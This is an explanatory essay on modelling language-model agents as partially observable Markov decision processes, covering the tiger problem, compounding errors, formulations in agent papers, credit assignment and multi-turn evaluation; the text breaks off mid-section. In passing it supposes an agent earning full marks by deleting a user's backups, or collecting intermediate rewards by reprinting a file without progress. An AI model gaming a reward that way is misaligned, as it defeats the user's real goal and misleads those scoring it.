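# Why single-step tests miss sequential decision-making, and how LLM agents are modelled as partially observable Markov decision processes

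## What a partially observable Markov decision process is, and what a single-answer test leaves out

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) is a mathematical model of acting over time when the true state of the world is hidden. At each step, an agent chooses an action, the world changes, sometimes partly at random, and the agent receives evidence about the result that may be incomplete or wrong. The agent aims to collect as much reward as possible over the whole run. Operations researchers developed the model from the 1960s onwards for problems such as machine maintenance. Artificial intelligence researchers adopted it in the 1990s for robots and automated planning, and it is now the standard way to describe agents built on large language models (LLMs). An LLM agent is a program in which a language model reads text, takes an action such as running a command or asking a customer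 a question, reads what comes back, and repeats this until the task ends.

Many tests of language models use single-step evaluation, in which the model gets one complete input, such as an exam question, and the tester scores one output. These tests are cheap, easy to repeat, and sufficient for some purposes. But an agent also has to decide what to find out, often has to act before it knows everything, and then has to deal with the consequences of its earlier actions. A single-answer test measures none of this. Modelling the agent's task as a POMDP lets us specify exactly what the test leaves out and, in a small enough case, quantify it.

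### The model

It helps to begin with the simpler case in which nothing is hidden, the Markov decision process (MDP). Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build one from four parts:

- S, the set of states. A state is everything about the environment that determines what happens next.
- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the transition function: the probability that the world ends up in state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s.
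- R(s, a), the reward function: the number the agent receives, on average, for taking action a in state s.

"Markov" refers to the assumption that, given the current state and action, earlier events don't change the probabilities of what comes next. Since the agent sees the state, its policy (the rule for picking actions) can be a table with one entry per state.

A POMDP keeps all four parts but takes away the agent's view of the state. In its place come two more:

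- Ω, the set of observations the agent can receive.
- O(o | s′, a), the observation function: the probability of observing o when action a has led to state s′.

The objective is the same in both models. The agent should follow the policy that maximizes the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, makes later rewards count for less. A discount factor below 1 is equivalent to a run that has a chance of 1 − γ of ending after each step. For a task with a definite end we can fix the number of steps, called the horizon, and set γ to 1. The objective is then just the expected total reward over an episode, one complete run from the starting state to the end.

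The policy can no longer depend on the state, because the agent doesn't know it. Reacting to the latest observation alone works badly. In an office building where many corridor junctions look alike, a robot that does this will do the same thing at every one of them. The agent needs its history, the sequence of its past actions and observations. Histories keep growing, though, and there is a summary of fixed size that loses nothing of use. This is the belief state b, which gives a probability to each possible state in the light of the history. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule yields the new belief:

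b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × [ Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) × b(s) ] ÷ Pr(o | b, a)

The sum in brackets gives the probability of each possible current state, based on the probabilities of the previous states and the agent's action. Multiplying by O accounts for how likely the observation is in each current state. The denominator scales the results so that the probabilities add up to one.

Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a corridor with four squares, where only the third, the goal, looks different from the rest. A move succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way. An agent that knows only that it is not at the goal assigns a probability of one third to each of squares 1, 2 and 4. After it moves east and does not see the goal, those probabilities become 0.10, 0.45 and 0.45. After it moves east again and still does not see the goal, they become 0.10, 0.16 and 0.74, so it is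 probably in square 4, at the east end. The agent can infer this without seeing anything distinctive, because it knows how its moves work and has twice failed to see the goal.

Given the belief state, no further detail of the history would help the agent predict the state or earn more reward. So we can treat beliefs as the states of a new, fully observed MDP and solve that instead. The idea goes back to Åström's *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (1965). Smallwood and Sondik showed in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* that, with finitely many steps left, the best attainable reward is a convex, piecewise linear function of the belief. This means roughly that an agent does better when it is nearly certain of the state than when it is unsure, and it lets an algorithm compute the function. Cassandra, Kaelbling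 and Littman brought the approach from operations research to artificial intelligence in *Acting Optimally in Partially Observable Stochastic Domains* (1994), which they expanded four years later.

### The tiger problem

In the standard small example, which *Statistical Inference in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) traces to that 1994 paper, an agent stands in front of two closed doors. A tiger is equally likely to be behind either one. The agent receives a reward of +10 for opening the safe door and −100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also listen, which gives a reward of −1 and leaves the tiger where it is. When it listens, it hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time and on the wrong side 15% of the time. For now, we assume the episode ends when a door opens.

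Opening a door at once is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. Suppose instead that the agent listens and hears the tiger on the left. Listening moves nothing, so only the observation part of the update matters, and the belief that the tiger is on the left becomes

(0.85 × 0.5) ÷ (0.85 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.5) = 0.85.

Opening the right-hand door is now worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5, which is much better than before but still a loss on average. If a second sound also comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.7225 ÷ 0.745, or about 0.97, and opening the door is worth about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, it cancels the first and the belief returns to 0.5.

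This suggests listening in pairs until both sounds in a pair agree, then opening the other door. A pair agrees 74.5% of the time, so the agent listens about 2.7 times on average and nets about 6.7 − 2.7 = +4. Because a split pair cancels out, this is the same as listening until one side leads by two. An agent could also wait for a larger lead, and the same arithmetic gives the following.

| Lead before opening | Chance of the safe door | Average number of listens | Average total for one episode | Average per step if the game restarts |
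|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (open at once) | 50% | 0 | −45 | −45 |
| 1 | 85% | 1 | −7.5 | −3.8 |
| 2 | 97.0% | 2.7 | +4.0 | +1.08 |
| 3 | 99.5% | 4.2 | +5.2 | +0.98 |
| 4 | 99.9% | 5.7 | +4.2 | +0.63 |

In a single episode without discounting, a lead of three is best. Kaelbling and colleagues study a discounted version that continues indefinitely, with the tiger moving to a random door after each opening. They find that the agent should then act on a lead of two. The last column suggests that this is because extra listening also delays the next prize when the game restarts. *Convex Is Back* (2025) makes the general point that the best policy depends on how many times the agent plays. The required lead also depends on the quality of the evidence. In the repeated game, it rises from two to five when the hearing is right only 65% of the time.

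The value of information is the difference between the reward an agent can expect with a piece of information and the reward it can expect without it. Gathering the information is worthwhile when this difference exceeds the reward given up to get it. After the agent listens once, the expected reward for opening the better door rises from −45 to −6.5, a gain of 38.5, while listening reduces the reward by 1. Knowing where the tiger is would guarantee +10, and the agent can already expect about +5.2 by listening well, so being told the location is worth at most about 4.8. A POMDP needs no separate calculation for this, because listening is an action like any other and its effect on later reward is included in the total. The model doesn't distinguish between acting to learn and acting to change the world, and most actions do some of both. For example, a robot that drives into a dead end has moved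 and has also learned something about the map.

An agent that opens a door at random straight away averages −45 in the game, while one that listens until it has heard the tiger behind one door two more times than behind the other averages +4. If a tester instead tells both agents in a single prompt that the tiger is behind the left door and asks which door to open, both choose the right-hand door and score +10. This test doesn't show the 49-point difference between the agents, and adding more questions of the same kind would not reveal it.

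Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, tested GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, on this game. They gave it one noisy reading and let it choose between listening again and opening a door. It opened a door at once in all 40 games, and did the same in another 40 when they had it keep a running account of its beliefs in prose. In each set of 40 it found the safe door in 32 games, so its average reward was −12 per game despite 80% accuracy. When they computed the belief by Bayes' rule and showed the model only those probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door, found the safe door in 38 games and averaged about +3. I would not read much into the size of the improvement, because the sample is small, the model found the safe door in only 21 of 25 games when that last set-up was repeated, and current models are far stronger than GPT-4o.

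### What the single answer leaves out

One-prompt tests of real tasks have the same flaw as the one-prompt version of the tiger game. Whoever writes a complete prompt has already decided which facts matter, found them, and left out the rest, so a model that would never have asked for those facts gets the same score as one that would. This matters because, as *CaRT* (2025) notes, standard LLMs typically answer a query without seeking more information, even when the query leaves out something critical.

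A single-step test can partly fix this. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) describes one in which a model sees an incomplete problem and must say how much information is missing and which variables would supply it. This measures whether the model recognizes the gap. In a separate, multi-turn test, the model can query one variable per turn and decides each time whether to query again or answer. That test scores both whether the final answer is right and whether the model had acquired enough information to determine it. The second check is useful because a model that guesses is sometimes right, as it would be half the time in the tiger game.

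In a single-step test the tester picks every input, whereas in a real run the agent's own earlier actions help determine what it sees next. If a tester writes out a history (tiger heard left, then right, then left) and asks for the next move, this does test a decision under uncertainty. But an agent that always opens a door at once would never have reached that history, so its answer there has no bearing on how it does in the game. Tests on recorded decisions have the same weakness when someone else's choices produced the record. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that once an early mistake has disturbed the state, the agent makes its later decisions under a different distribution of states. A model may therefore do well in situations reached through someone else's competent choices but badly in those its own choices lead to. The timing of the input can also matter, since models tend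 to do worse when an instruction reaches them over several turns than when they get it all at once.

Single-step evaluation also removes the decision of when to stop, because the model has to answer immediately. In the tiger game, most of the reward depends on that decision. Stopping after one sound turns an average gain of 4 into an average loss of 7.5, while listening for too long gradually reduces the reward.

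A test that ends with the first answer also leaves out recovery from misleading evidence. The first sound misleads the agent 15% of the time. When it does, an agent that opens a door after one sound always meets the tiger. An agent that waits until it has heard two more sounds from one side than the other still finds the safe door in about 82% of these cases, because later sounds usually correct the first.

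### Compounding errors

People also often argue that small error rates compound over many steps. If an agent gets each of 20 steps right independently with probability 0.95, and a single error ruins the run, it succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give the same baseline in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* for a per-step accuracy of 0.99. The chance of a faultless run then falls below one half at 69 steps.

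*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) runs the calculation backwards to find the longest task that a model with step accuracy p can finish with probability s. Under the same assumptions, that length is ln s ÷ ln p steps. For a 50% chance of finishing, this gives about 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Two models that score 99% and 99.9% on a single-step test look almost the same, but under these assumptions the second can handle tasks about ten times as long.

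This result depends heavily on the assumptions, and real agents break them because their steps are not independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 agent runs in software engineering, computer use and science, and found that one wrong step makes the next roughly 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong. For example, if an agent errs 3% of the time after a correct step and 40% of the time after a wrong one, about 95.2% of its steps are correct in the long run. The formula then predicts that 38% of 20-step runs will be free of error. The actual figure is about 53%, because the errors are concentrated in fewer runs, which have more errors each on average.

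The early errors may not cause the later ones, since hard tasks would also produce errors that cluster. Wang and colleagues raise this concern about most of the evidence. They give more weight to an experiment by Sinha and colleagues, who planted wrong outputs in a model's history and found that its later accuracy fell.

Agents can also recover from a mistake, which contradicts the other assumption, that one error ruins the run. After a first mistake, the agents that Rahman and colleagues studied still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, while in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. The environment made a large difference. Software agents tended to miss their own errors but recover anyway, because the feedback they got revealed what they had overlooked. Computer-use agents more often noticed that something was wrong but stayed stuck. Step accuracy alone would not have predicted this. *ReflectPO*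 (2026) reports worse results for a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, which on two multi-turn benchmarks later repaired 18.74% of its wrong steps and corrected every error in 14.19% of the runs that contained one.

An agent's ability to recover from errors can greatly affect whether it survives a long run. In an illustrative model from Wang and colleagues, a clean run has a 0.03 probability of picking up an error at each step, and a run with an uncorrected error has a 0.05 probability of failing permanently at each step. About 10% of runs survive 100 steps if the agent never repairs errors, compared with about 60% if it has a 25% chance of repairing an error at each step.

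Engineering can sometimes keep errors from compounding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) splits a task into the smallest possible pieces, so that an agent can concentrate on one at a time and make fewer errors on each. This presumably works best when each piece can come with everything the agent needs to do it. An agent may do better or worse than the 0.36 from the simple formula, and the only way to find out is to run it.

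### When one answer is enough, and why the whole plan rarely fits in it

Kaelbling and colleagues observe that an agent needs no feedback if it knows the starting state and the effects of its actions are certain. It can work out the entire plan beforehand. A single-step test suffices in much the same conditions, when the prompt contains everything relevant and nothing follows the answer. Translating a paragraph or proving a stated theorem fits this description reasonably well. Single-step tests are also good for checking the parts of a larger skill. An agent that opens the left door after reading that the tiger is on the left will not do well in the full game, so a low score on the simple question is evidence of poor performance there, though a high score is little evidence of good performance.

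A single-step test could ask the model to write down its whole policy in one answer. This works for the tiger problem, where "Listen until one side leads by two, then open the other door" is a complete policy and a tester can compute what it earns. But a model that can state a rule may still fail to follow it over hundreds of steps. The larger difficulty is that for most tasks nobody can write down the best policy. There is no known way to bound the size of the best plan from the size of the problem, and finding that plan is hard even in principle.

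The result usually cited on how partial observability affects the difficulty of planning comes from Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, in *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes*. When the agent can see the state, an algorithm can find the best policy in polynomial time, which grows manageably with the size of the problem. When the state is only partially observed, the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, and even less likely than NP-complete problems to have a fast algorithm. They also show that even after unlimited preparation, an agent probably could not carry out the best policy efficiently as it went along.

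In 1998 Kaelbling and colleagues reported that their exact algorithm became impractical beyond about 15 states and 15 observations, although approximate methods had given them a very good solution to a navigation problem with 89 states. A customer's account or a software repository has vastly more states. In the tiger problem, no policy can average more than about +5.2 per episode, so we can judge an agent against that figure. Designers of realistic agent tests have no such figure and mostly have to compare agents with one another or with people.

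## How papers on LLM agents write their tasks as POMDPs

Suppose a user writes to an agent, "My nightly backup has stopped. Please fix it." The backup program takes its destination from a system-wide settings file, unless a second file in the user's home folder gives a different one. Here the second file gives the path of a disk the user unplugged last month. The agent can run commands on the computer and send messages to the user. When the agent declares the job finished, a script starts a backup and checks whether a new copy appears.

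| Part of the POMDP | In an LLM agent | In the backup task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Files, databases, running programs, the user's intentions | Both settings files, the attached disks, the user's wish to keep the old copies |
| Action | A tool call or a message | Printing a file, editing a line, asking the user a question |
| Transition | What the call or message changes | An edit changes the file; printing it changes nothing |
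| Observation | Tool output or the user's reply | The text of the printed file |
| Policy | The model, given the text in its context | The choice of the next command after reading the session so far |
| Reward | Usually one check at the end | 1 if the new copy appears, otherwise 0 |

We could write down a belief state for this task, starting with a probability of 0.6 that the fault is in the system file, 0.3 that it is in the user's file and 0.1 that the disk is full. If the agent prints the system file and finds nothing wrong, Bayes' rule gives 0.75 for the user's file and 0.25 for the full disk. An LLM agent normally has only the text of the session, not these probabilities. Chattopadhayay and Halder describe how the harness, the software around the model, turns this history into a prompt, the model continues the prompt, and a parser extracts an action from the continuation. Asking the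 model to reason first, or giving it a scratchpad, changes the text, but the agent is still a rule that maps histories to actions.

### Five versions of the model

Published formulations of agent tasks differ more than you would expect from their shared name, POMDP. Two of the five papers compared here use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error with rewards. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains agents from scratch in several environments, while *Agent Lightning* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains the models inside agents that developers have already built. *DORA Explorer* (Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino, 2026) is meant to make agents attempt more varied actions. *UProp* (Duan, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2025) estimates how uncertain an agent's decisions are, and *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tests agents that handle customer records.

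| Formulation | What the policy depends on, as written | One action | Randomness in the environment | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | The state | One turn, with its reasoning | None | One score from 0 to 1 at the end |
| Gurjar and colleagues | The history | The command parsed from the model's text | Starting state, transitions, observations | At every step |
| Luo and colleagues | The model's current input | All tokens of one model call | Transitions, usually unknown | At any step, often only the last |
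| Duan and colleagues | The instruction, past decisions and observations | One decision | None, given the past decisions | Not part of the model |
| Banerjee and colleagues | Visible dialogue, tool results, current instructions and tool descriptions | A tool call or message | Simulated user, seeded tools | Pass or fail at the end |

### What the policy can see

In Xi and colleagues' formula, the agent draws its action from π(a | s), where s is the state of the environment. Taken literally, this means the agent already knows which settings file is broken and has no reason to look. Their code instead appends every environment reply and model response to a list of messages, from which the model generates its next response. The trained agent therefore acts on its history, as in the formulation by Gurjar and colleagues. The code also stores the environment's reply in a field named "state", which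 may explain the notation.

Many papers use "state" to include the interaction history. In *Represented but Not Used* (2026), a "decision state" is the current observation together with that history. *Recursive Semantic Divergence for LLM Agent Consistency* (2026) treats the history itself as the belief state, which turns the POMDP into an MDP whose states are histories. This is valid because anyone who knows the POMDP's model can compute the belief from the history, but it loses the compression that beliefs provide. In the tiger problem, hearing the tiger on the left and then on the right leads to the same belief as hearing it on the right and then on the left, so a sensible agent treats the two histories alike. A language model receives them as different texts and may act differently. *Recursive Semantic Divergence* also describes the transitions between histories as deterministic, because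 each new history is the old one with an action and an observation appended. However, the agent can't know in advance which observation will be appended.

*Expanding LLM Agent Boundaries with Strategy-Guided Exploration* (2026) makes a simplification that is harder to defend. The paper declares a POMDP, omits several elements "for brevity", and writes the next observation as a function of only the last observation and action. Suppose the backup agent edits the user's file, checks the date, and then prints the file. The printed text depends on the edit, but neither the date nor the print command contains any information about it. If the formula were right, the latest observation would serve as the state and nothing relevant would be hidden.

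### Tokens, calls and commands as actions

A language model produces text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. A designer can define an action as a single token, the whole response, or only the command that the parser extracts.

An episode is longer if each token counts as an action than if each call does. If an agent repairs the backup in six calls of 200 tokens each, the episode has 6 actions if calls are counted and 1,200 if tokens are. With a discount factor of 0.99 per action, the final reward keeps 95% of its value at the first call, but less than 0.001% at the first token. A token-level formulation therefore needs a discount factor of 1 or very close to it.

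The choice of action also changes what a transition looks like. *Turn-PPO* (2025) points out that, with tokens as actions, the next state is usually the current text plus one token, but at the end of a response a whole block of tool output arrives at once. This makes it harder to train a critic, a second model that predicts how much reward is still to come. Luo and colleagues avoid this by treating all the tokens from one model call as a single action. With this definition, an agent that writes a search query, receives documents and then writes an answer takes two actions, however long the answer is.

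To explore, an agent should probably vary whole commands rather than individual tokens. Developers often raise a model's temperature, a setting that makes less likely tokens more common, hoping the agent will try new things. Gurjar and colleagues object that differently worded outputs can still parse into the same action, or into no valid action. Conversely, "open the wooden door" and "open the wooden box" differ by one word but have different results. Their method asks the model for a list of candidate commands, discards those the agent has already tried at the current observation, scores each remaining command as a whole, and samples one according to the scores.

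They first tested the method on a bandit problem, in which Llama-3.1 8B, a small model, chose 500 times among options with unknown payoff rates. At temperature 0, in 90% of runs it never chose the best option in the second half. With the new method it chose the best option 70% of the time, compared with 82% for a classical algorithm. But raising the temperature to 1.5 alone gave 67.5%, and each of the language model's figures averages only 20 runs, so the bandit is weak evidence for sampling whole actions. The text games are better evidence. On one set, TextWorld, Qwen-2.5 7B, another small model, scored 45.5% with the new method, up from 31.4% with a standard prompting method.

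### Where the randomness enters

The survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (2025) gives an example of a random transition, in which a command to turn off the lights works 90% of the time and otherwise fails because of network delay or a system error. Xi and colleagues assume that transitions are never random, but their tasks can still be partially observable. In the backup task, the agent would not know at the start which file was at fault even if every command did the same thing each time.

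Duan and colleagues call their model a "stochastic" MDP, but they assume that the agent's past decisions fully determine what it observes, so all the randomness comes from the language model's sampling. This suits their aim of dividing an agent's uncertainty at a given step into a part from that step and a part inherited from earlier ones. Suppose the backup agent opens one of the two settings files with equal probability and then always edits the file it opened. A method that examines only the second step finds no uncertainty, because the first choice determines the second. At the start of the task, however, the agent is equally likely to edit either file, so the second choice has one bit of uncertainty, all of it inherited. Duan and colleagues estimate the inherited part by sampling several alternatives at each step of a run. On operating-system tasks and questions that require several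 searches, their method beat the single-step methods by 2.3 to 11 points on AUROC, a measure of how well a score separates good answers from bad ones.

The assumption is reasonable for a fresh copy of a computer or a fixed version of Wikipedia. It fails when a network connection drops or another language model plays the user, because two runs with identical decisions can then diverge, and the formula has no term for this variation.

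Banerjee and colleagues include a simulated user that writes each message in response to the agent's previous reply, as in τ-bench, an earlier customer-service benchmark. The tools run under a fixed random seed. They ran all 555 tasks three times. The leading system, Gemini 3.8 Flash, passed 480 tasks in the second run and 480 in the third, but the result changed on 30 tasks. The repeats can't show how much of this variation came from the agent and how much from the simulated user, since both sample their text.

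### Whether the instruction belongs to the state

Xi and colleagues define a set of instructions separate from the states, and let the reward depend on both the instruction and the state. *MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a test of agents with 250 tools, also lists the instructions separately, but defines the reward as a function of the state alone. Separating the two is convenient because the same computer or website can then be used for many tasks. When the agent reads the full instruction at the start, the separation makes no mathematical difference, because the instruction is equivalent to a part of the state that never changes and is always visible.

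Including the user's wish in the hidden state matters when the user has said only part of what they want. The backup user, for example, would like to keep the old copies but hasn't said so. If the formulation includes only the typed instruction, the agent can't learn anything that affects the reward by asking the user, so a question only uses up a turn. If the hidden state includes the user's wish, asking can greatly increase the expected reward.

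In Banerjee and colleagues' model, the hidden state contains the simulated user's private instruction, the customer database, the interaction history, and anything else the simulator and tools track. It contains the history, even though the agent has seen most of it, because a state has to include everything that determines what happens next, and the user's next message depends on the conversation so far. The reward also depends on the history, because the final check covers the order of the agent's actions and any forbidden actions it attempted, as well as the final database.

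The agent doesn't see the list of checks either. It succeeds only if it passes every check the task declares. In one run, this rule caught a duplicated $15.50 purchase. The agent's reply, its actions and their order were all fine, but the customer had ended up with 310 loyalty points instead of 155. Grading only the reply would have overstated success by 10.5 to 11 percentage points for the four systems in that comparison. All sixteen systems tested scored between 64% and 84% when they had to pass every check.

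### Sharing one reward among many steps

*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes training on single prompts as a decision process with one state, the prompt, and one step. The reward then belongs to the one response. In an agent task, training has to divide the credit for a single result at the end among all the steps. Researchers call this problem credit assignment.

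GRPO, a common training method, gives every token the model wrote in a run the same credit. It runs the same task several times, subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight attempts at the backup task succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each token in a successful run gets +1.73 and each token in a failed run gets −0.58. A failed run may have found and corrected the broken file before restarting the wrong program, but training still discourages all of its steps. The method can still work because, over many attempts, correcting the file turns up more often in successful runs than in failed ones. *TRACE* (2026) points out that the final reward doesn't show which turns made a right answer more or less likely.

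*How Much, Then Where* (2026) separates two steps that GRPO combines: deciding how much credit an action deserves and spreading that credit over its tokens. When every token gets the same value, a long message counts more than a short command, even if the command fixed the problem. The proposed method sets each action's credit before taking its number of tokens into account.

Luo and colleagues also work in two stages. The first simply gives every call in a run the full final reward, and the second uses an existing method for single responses to distribute that reward over the tokens. They report steady improvement with this rule on database queries, questions that require document search, and arithmetic with a calculator. Developers can also add intermediate rewards based on monitoring data, such as whether a tool call returned without an error. These rewards give more frequent feedback,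 but an agent could collect them without making progress, for example by printing the same settings file ten times. Many other methods are more refined, and the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) counts 56 core ones.

### Training with a growing turn limit

Xi and colleagues give the fullest example of the POMDP formulation in use. They trained two small open models, Qwen-2.5 3B and 7B, in five environments: copies of real websites, a search engine, a crafting game, a grid world with text instructions and a simulated science laboratory. The models learned only from the reward at the end of each run, without first imitating expert examples.

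The main difficulty was choosing how many turns to allow the agent. On the search tasks, training with a limit of ten turns progressed faster at first but then collapsed, while training with a limit of five was stable but stopped improving. ScalingInter-RL therefore starts with a low limit and raises it in stages. The turn limit is the horizon of the POMDP, so each stage is a different problem with a different best policy. When few turns are left, gathering information is rarely worthwhile, and the agent learns to finish easy tasks directly. Later stages give it enough turns to explore and recover from mistakes.

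| Environment | Qwen-2.5 7B, untrained | Trained, ordinary method | Trained, growing limit | OpenAI o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Websites (WebArena) | 9.8% | 22.0% | 26.0% | 34.0% |
| Search | 18.8% | 34.0% | 38.3% | 49.5% |
| Crafting game (TextCraft) | 42.0% | 89.0% | 91.0% | 93.0% |
| Grid world (BabyAI) | 66.7% | 92.2% | 96.7% | 94.4% |
| Laboratory (SciWorld) | 1.5% | 50.5% | 57.0% | 41.5% |

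Training itself accounts for most of the gain, and the growing limit adds between 2 and 6.5 points. The website scores appear to rest on about 50 tasks, so the 4-point difference there amounts to two tasks. The models were also tested in the same environments they trained in, and Xi and colleagues leave transfer to unfamiliar environments for future work. The comparison with o3, a commercial model from 2025, shows that a small model can catch up with a much larger one on a familiar kind of task, but not that it is a better agent in general. The models improved most where the rules were clear and consistent, and less on websites and search.

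GRPO also did much better than REINFORCE++. In all three environments compared, the 3B model trained with GRPO beat the 7B model trained with REINFORCE++. Xi and colleagues suggest that this is because GRPO evaluates individual actions against a learned baseline. That seems doubtful, because GRPO's baseline is the group average and every action in a run gets the same value. A likelier reason is that GRPO compares attempts at the same task, whereas REINFORCE++ compares each attempt with the whole batch and so gives too much credit to actions that succeed only because the task is easy.

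### The objection that this is only notation

Removing the POMDP from most of these papers would not change their results. Xi and colleagues define a set of observations but no observation function. Hardly anyone computes a belief state, and nobody finds the best policy for a realistic task. According to *PABU* (2026), the practical reason is that designers know neither the dynamics of the environment nor the ideal way to turn a history into a belief. For the backup task, computing a belief state would require assigning a probability to every possible arrangement of the disk.

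The mathematics of training explains why researchers get by without these things. The probability of a whole run is a product of three kinds of terms: the policy's probability for each action, the environment's probability for each transition (including the starting state), and its probability for each observation. Training adjusts the model's parameters θ, which appear only in the policy terms. When we take the logarithm and differentiate, everything else drops out, leaving

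∇J(θ) = E[ r(τ) × Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | hₖ) ]

where J is the expected reward, τ is the run and hₖ is the history at step k. Researchers can estimate this by running the agent many times, without ever knowing the transition or observation function. So the objection is correct about the calculations.

Chattopadhayay and Halder are an exception. They did the full belief calculation, which helped in the tiger game but made no clear difference on their second task, a simulated network attack with 64 possible hidden states. The average reward there was −2.8 with computed beliefs, +7.9 when GPT-4o kept track of its beliefs in prose, and −5.4 with neither. Each average came from 40 runs, and the margins of error overlapped heavily.

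Writing a task as a POMDP requires designers to specify what is hidden, what changes and what counts as success, which can expose mistakes before anyone runs a model. In the backup task, the script gives full marks to an agent that deletes all the old copies. Including the user's wish in the state makes the mismatch between that wish and the reward obvious. Specifying what changes also matters in practice. Xi and colleagues added a function that restores the test websites after every episode, because otherwise one run's edits would become part of the next run's starting state.

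*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) gives a complete specification of a small task. At each of 20 steps, an agent either takes a reward of 1, which ends the episode, or waits. It receives 2 if it waits to the end. Some agents also see what other agents have done. The specification makes it clear that always waiting is the best policy and that the other agents' choices don't affect the payoff. The paper notes that without the other agents, the task is an ordinary MDP. The task therefore tests whether a model sticks to a plan rather than whether it can find things out. In about one run in six, the agent took the reward of 1 instead of waiting to the end, and seeing the other agents made almost no difference to that rate.

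This reply only works for designers who define each part of the POMDP. Listing the symbols and omitting their definitions for brevity doesn't make a designer think through the task, and a careful list in plain English would work about as well as the symbols. Banerjee and colleagues' description of their hidden state is useful because it is specific, and it uses very little mathematics.

### When the history no longer fits

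Conditioning on the history assumes that all of it fits in the model's context window, the maximum amount of text the model can take in at once. If each command and its output together use 4,000 tokens, a 200,000-token window is full after 50 steps, and the harness has to drop or summarize part of the history.

Different histories can then look the same to the model. Suppose the backup agent reads early on that the file in the home folder overrides the system file, and the harness later cuts that passage. The remaining text shows an edit to the system file and a backup that still fails, which is also what the agent would see if the disk were full. Only the full history would distinguish the two cases. The visible text is therefore no longer enough to choose the best action, and what happens next depends on information that was cut. The agent has a milder form of the problem faced by a robot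 that reacts only to the corridor junction in front of it. The agent can use another step to print the file again, provided it still knows that the file exists.

Luo and colleagues' formulation handles this better than most because it never assumes that the model sees the history. The observation is whatever input the harness builds for the current call, which may be a summary of earlier steps. The drawback is that the harness becomes part of the environment. If a developer changes how it summarizes, the observation function changes too, so a score reflects the model and harness together.

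In MCP-Bench, Wang and colleagues summarize tool outputs before the agent plans its next step, because some are very long. They use "state" to mean the state of the world in their formal definition and the agent's memory in their planning algorithm. The agent updates this memory from the summaries. If a summary of the settings file left out the line about the override, the agent could recover it only by calling the tool again and getting a better summary.

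## The same instruction given at once or over several turns

A model can also lose track of a task when its whole history fits easily in the context window. *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) provides the best-known evidence, from tests that gave models the same instructions either in one message or in pieces over several. No task needed more than 20,000 tokens of context, and most fitted within 8,000. The model ends up with the same information either way, so the difference in its scores shows how much the timing matters.

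### How the comparison works

One of the instructions is a school maths problem. Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs. This raises the value of the house by 150%, and the model has to work out his profit. The rise is 150% of $80,000, or $120,000, so the house is now worth $200,000 and the profit is $70,000. Laban and colleagues split the problem into five "shards", short messages that mostly add one fact each:

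1. A friend, Josh, has sold his home, and the user wants to know his profit.
2. He paid $80,000 for it.
3. He spent $50,000 on repairs.
4. The value of the house went up by 150%.
5. The user knows nothing else and asks again for the profit.

A language model drafts the shards. The first must state the goal, and the others must make sense in any order. The team then checks that a model given all the shards in one message scores at least 80% of what it scores with the original wording, and edits the shards by hand.

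GPT-4o-mini simulates the user. It has all the shards and reveals at most one per turn, whichever fits best. If a response from the model under test includes a question about repairs, the simulated user can reply with the third shard. Whenever the tested model gives a complete answer, the software extracts and scores it. The conversation ends when an answer is right or the shards run out, and its score is that of its best answer.

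| Condition | What the model receives | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| FULL | The original instruction in one message | The baseline |
| CONCAT | All the shards as a list in one message | The effect of rewording, compared with FULL |
| SHARDED | One shard per turn | The effect of spreading the information out, compared with CONCAT |
| RECAP | SHARDED, then a last message repeating every shard | Whether a complete reminder repairs the damage |
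| SNOWBALL | One new shard per turn, with all earlier shards repeated | Whether constant reminders prevent the damage |

The main experiment used the FULL, CONCAT and SHARDED conditions. Laban and colleagues tested 15 models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, on about 100 instructions for each of six tasks: Python functions, database queries, calls to software tools, maths problems, table captions, and summaries with citations. They ran every instruction ten times per model and condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations.

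Scores were lower in SHARDED than in FULL for 87 of the 88 combinations of model and task. Rewording explains little of this drop, because CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. Having several turns isn't enough by itself to cause the drop. In a side experiment, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated a document about as well when it arrived two sentences at a time as when they got it all at once. Each new message in the translation task only adds to the answer, whereas a new message in the house problem can change the whole answer.

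### Where the 25 points and the 39% come from

Laban and colleagues give two figures for the drop that don't seem to match. In their introduction, average performance falls from 90 to 65, a loss of 25 points, or 28%. But they also give the average drop as 39%.

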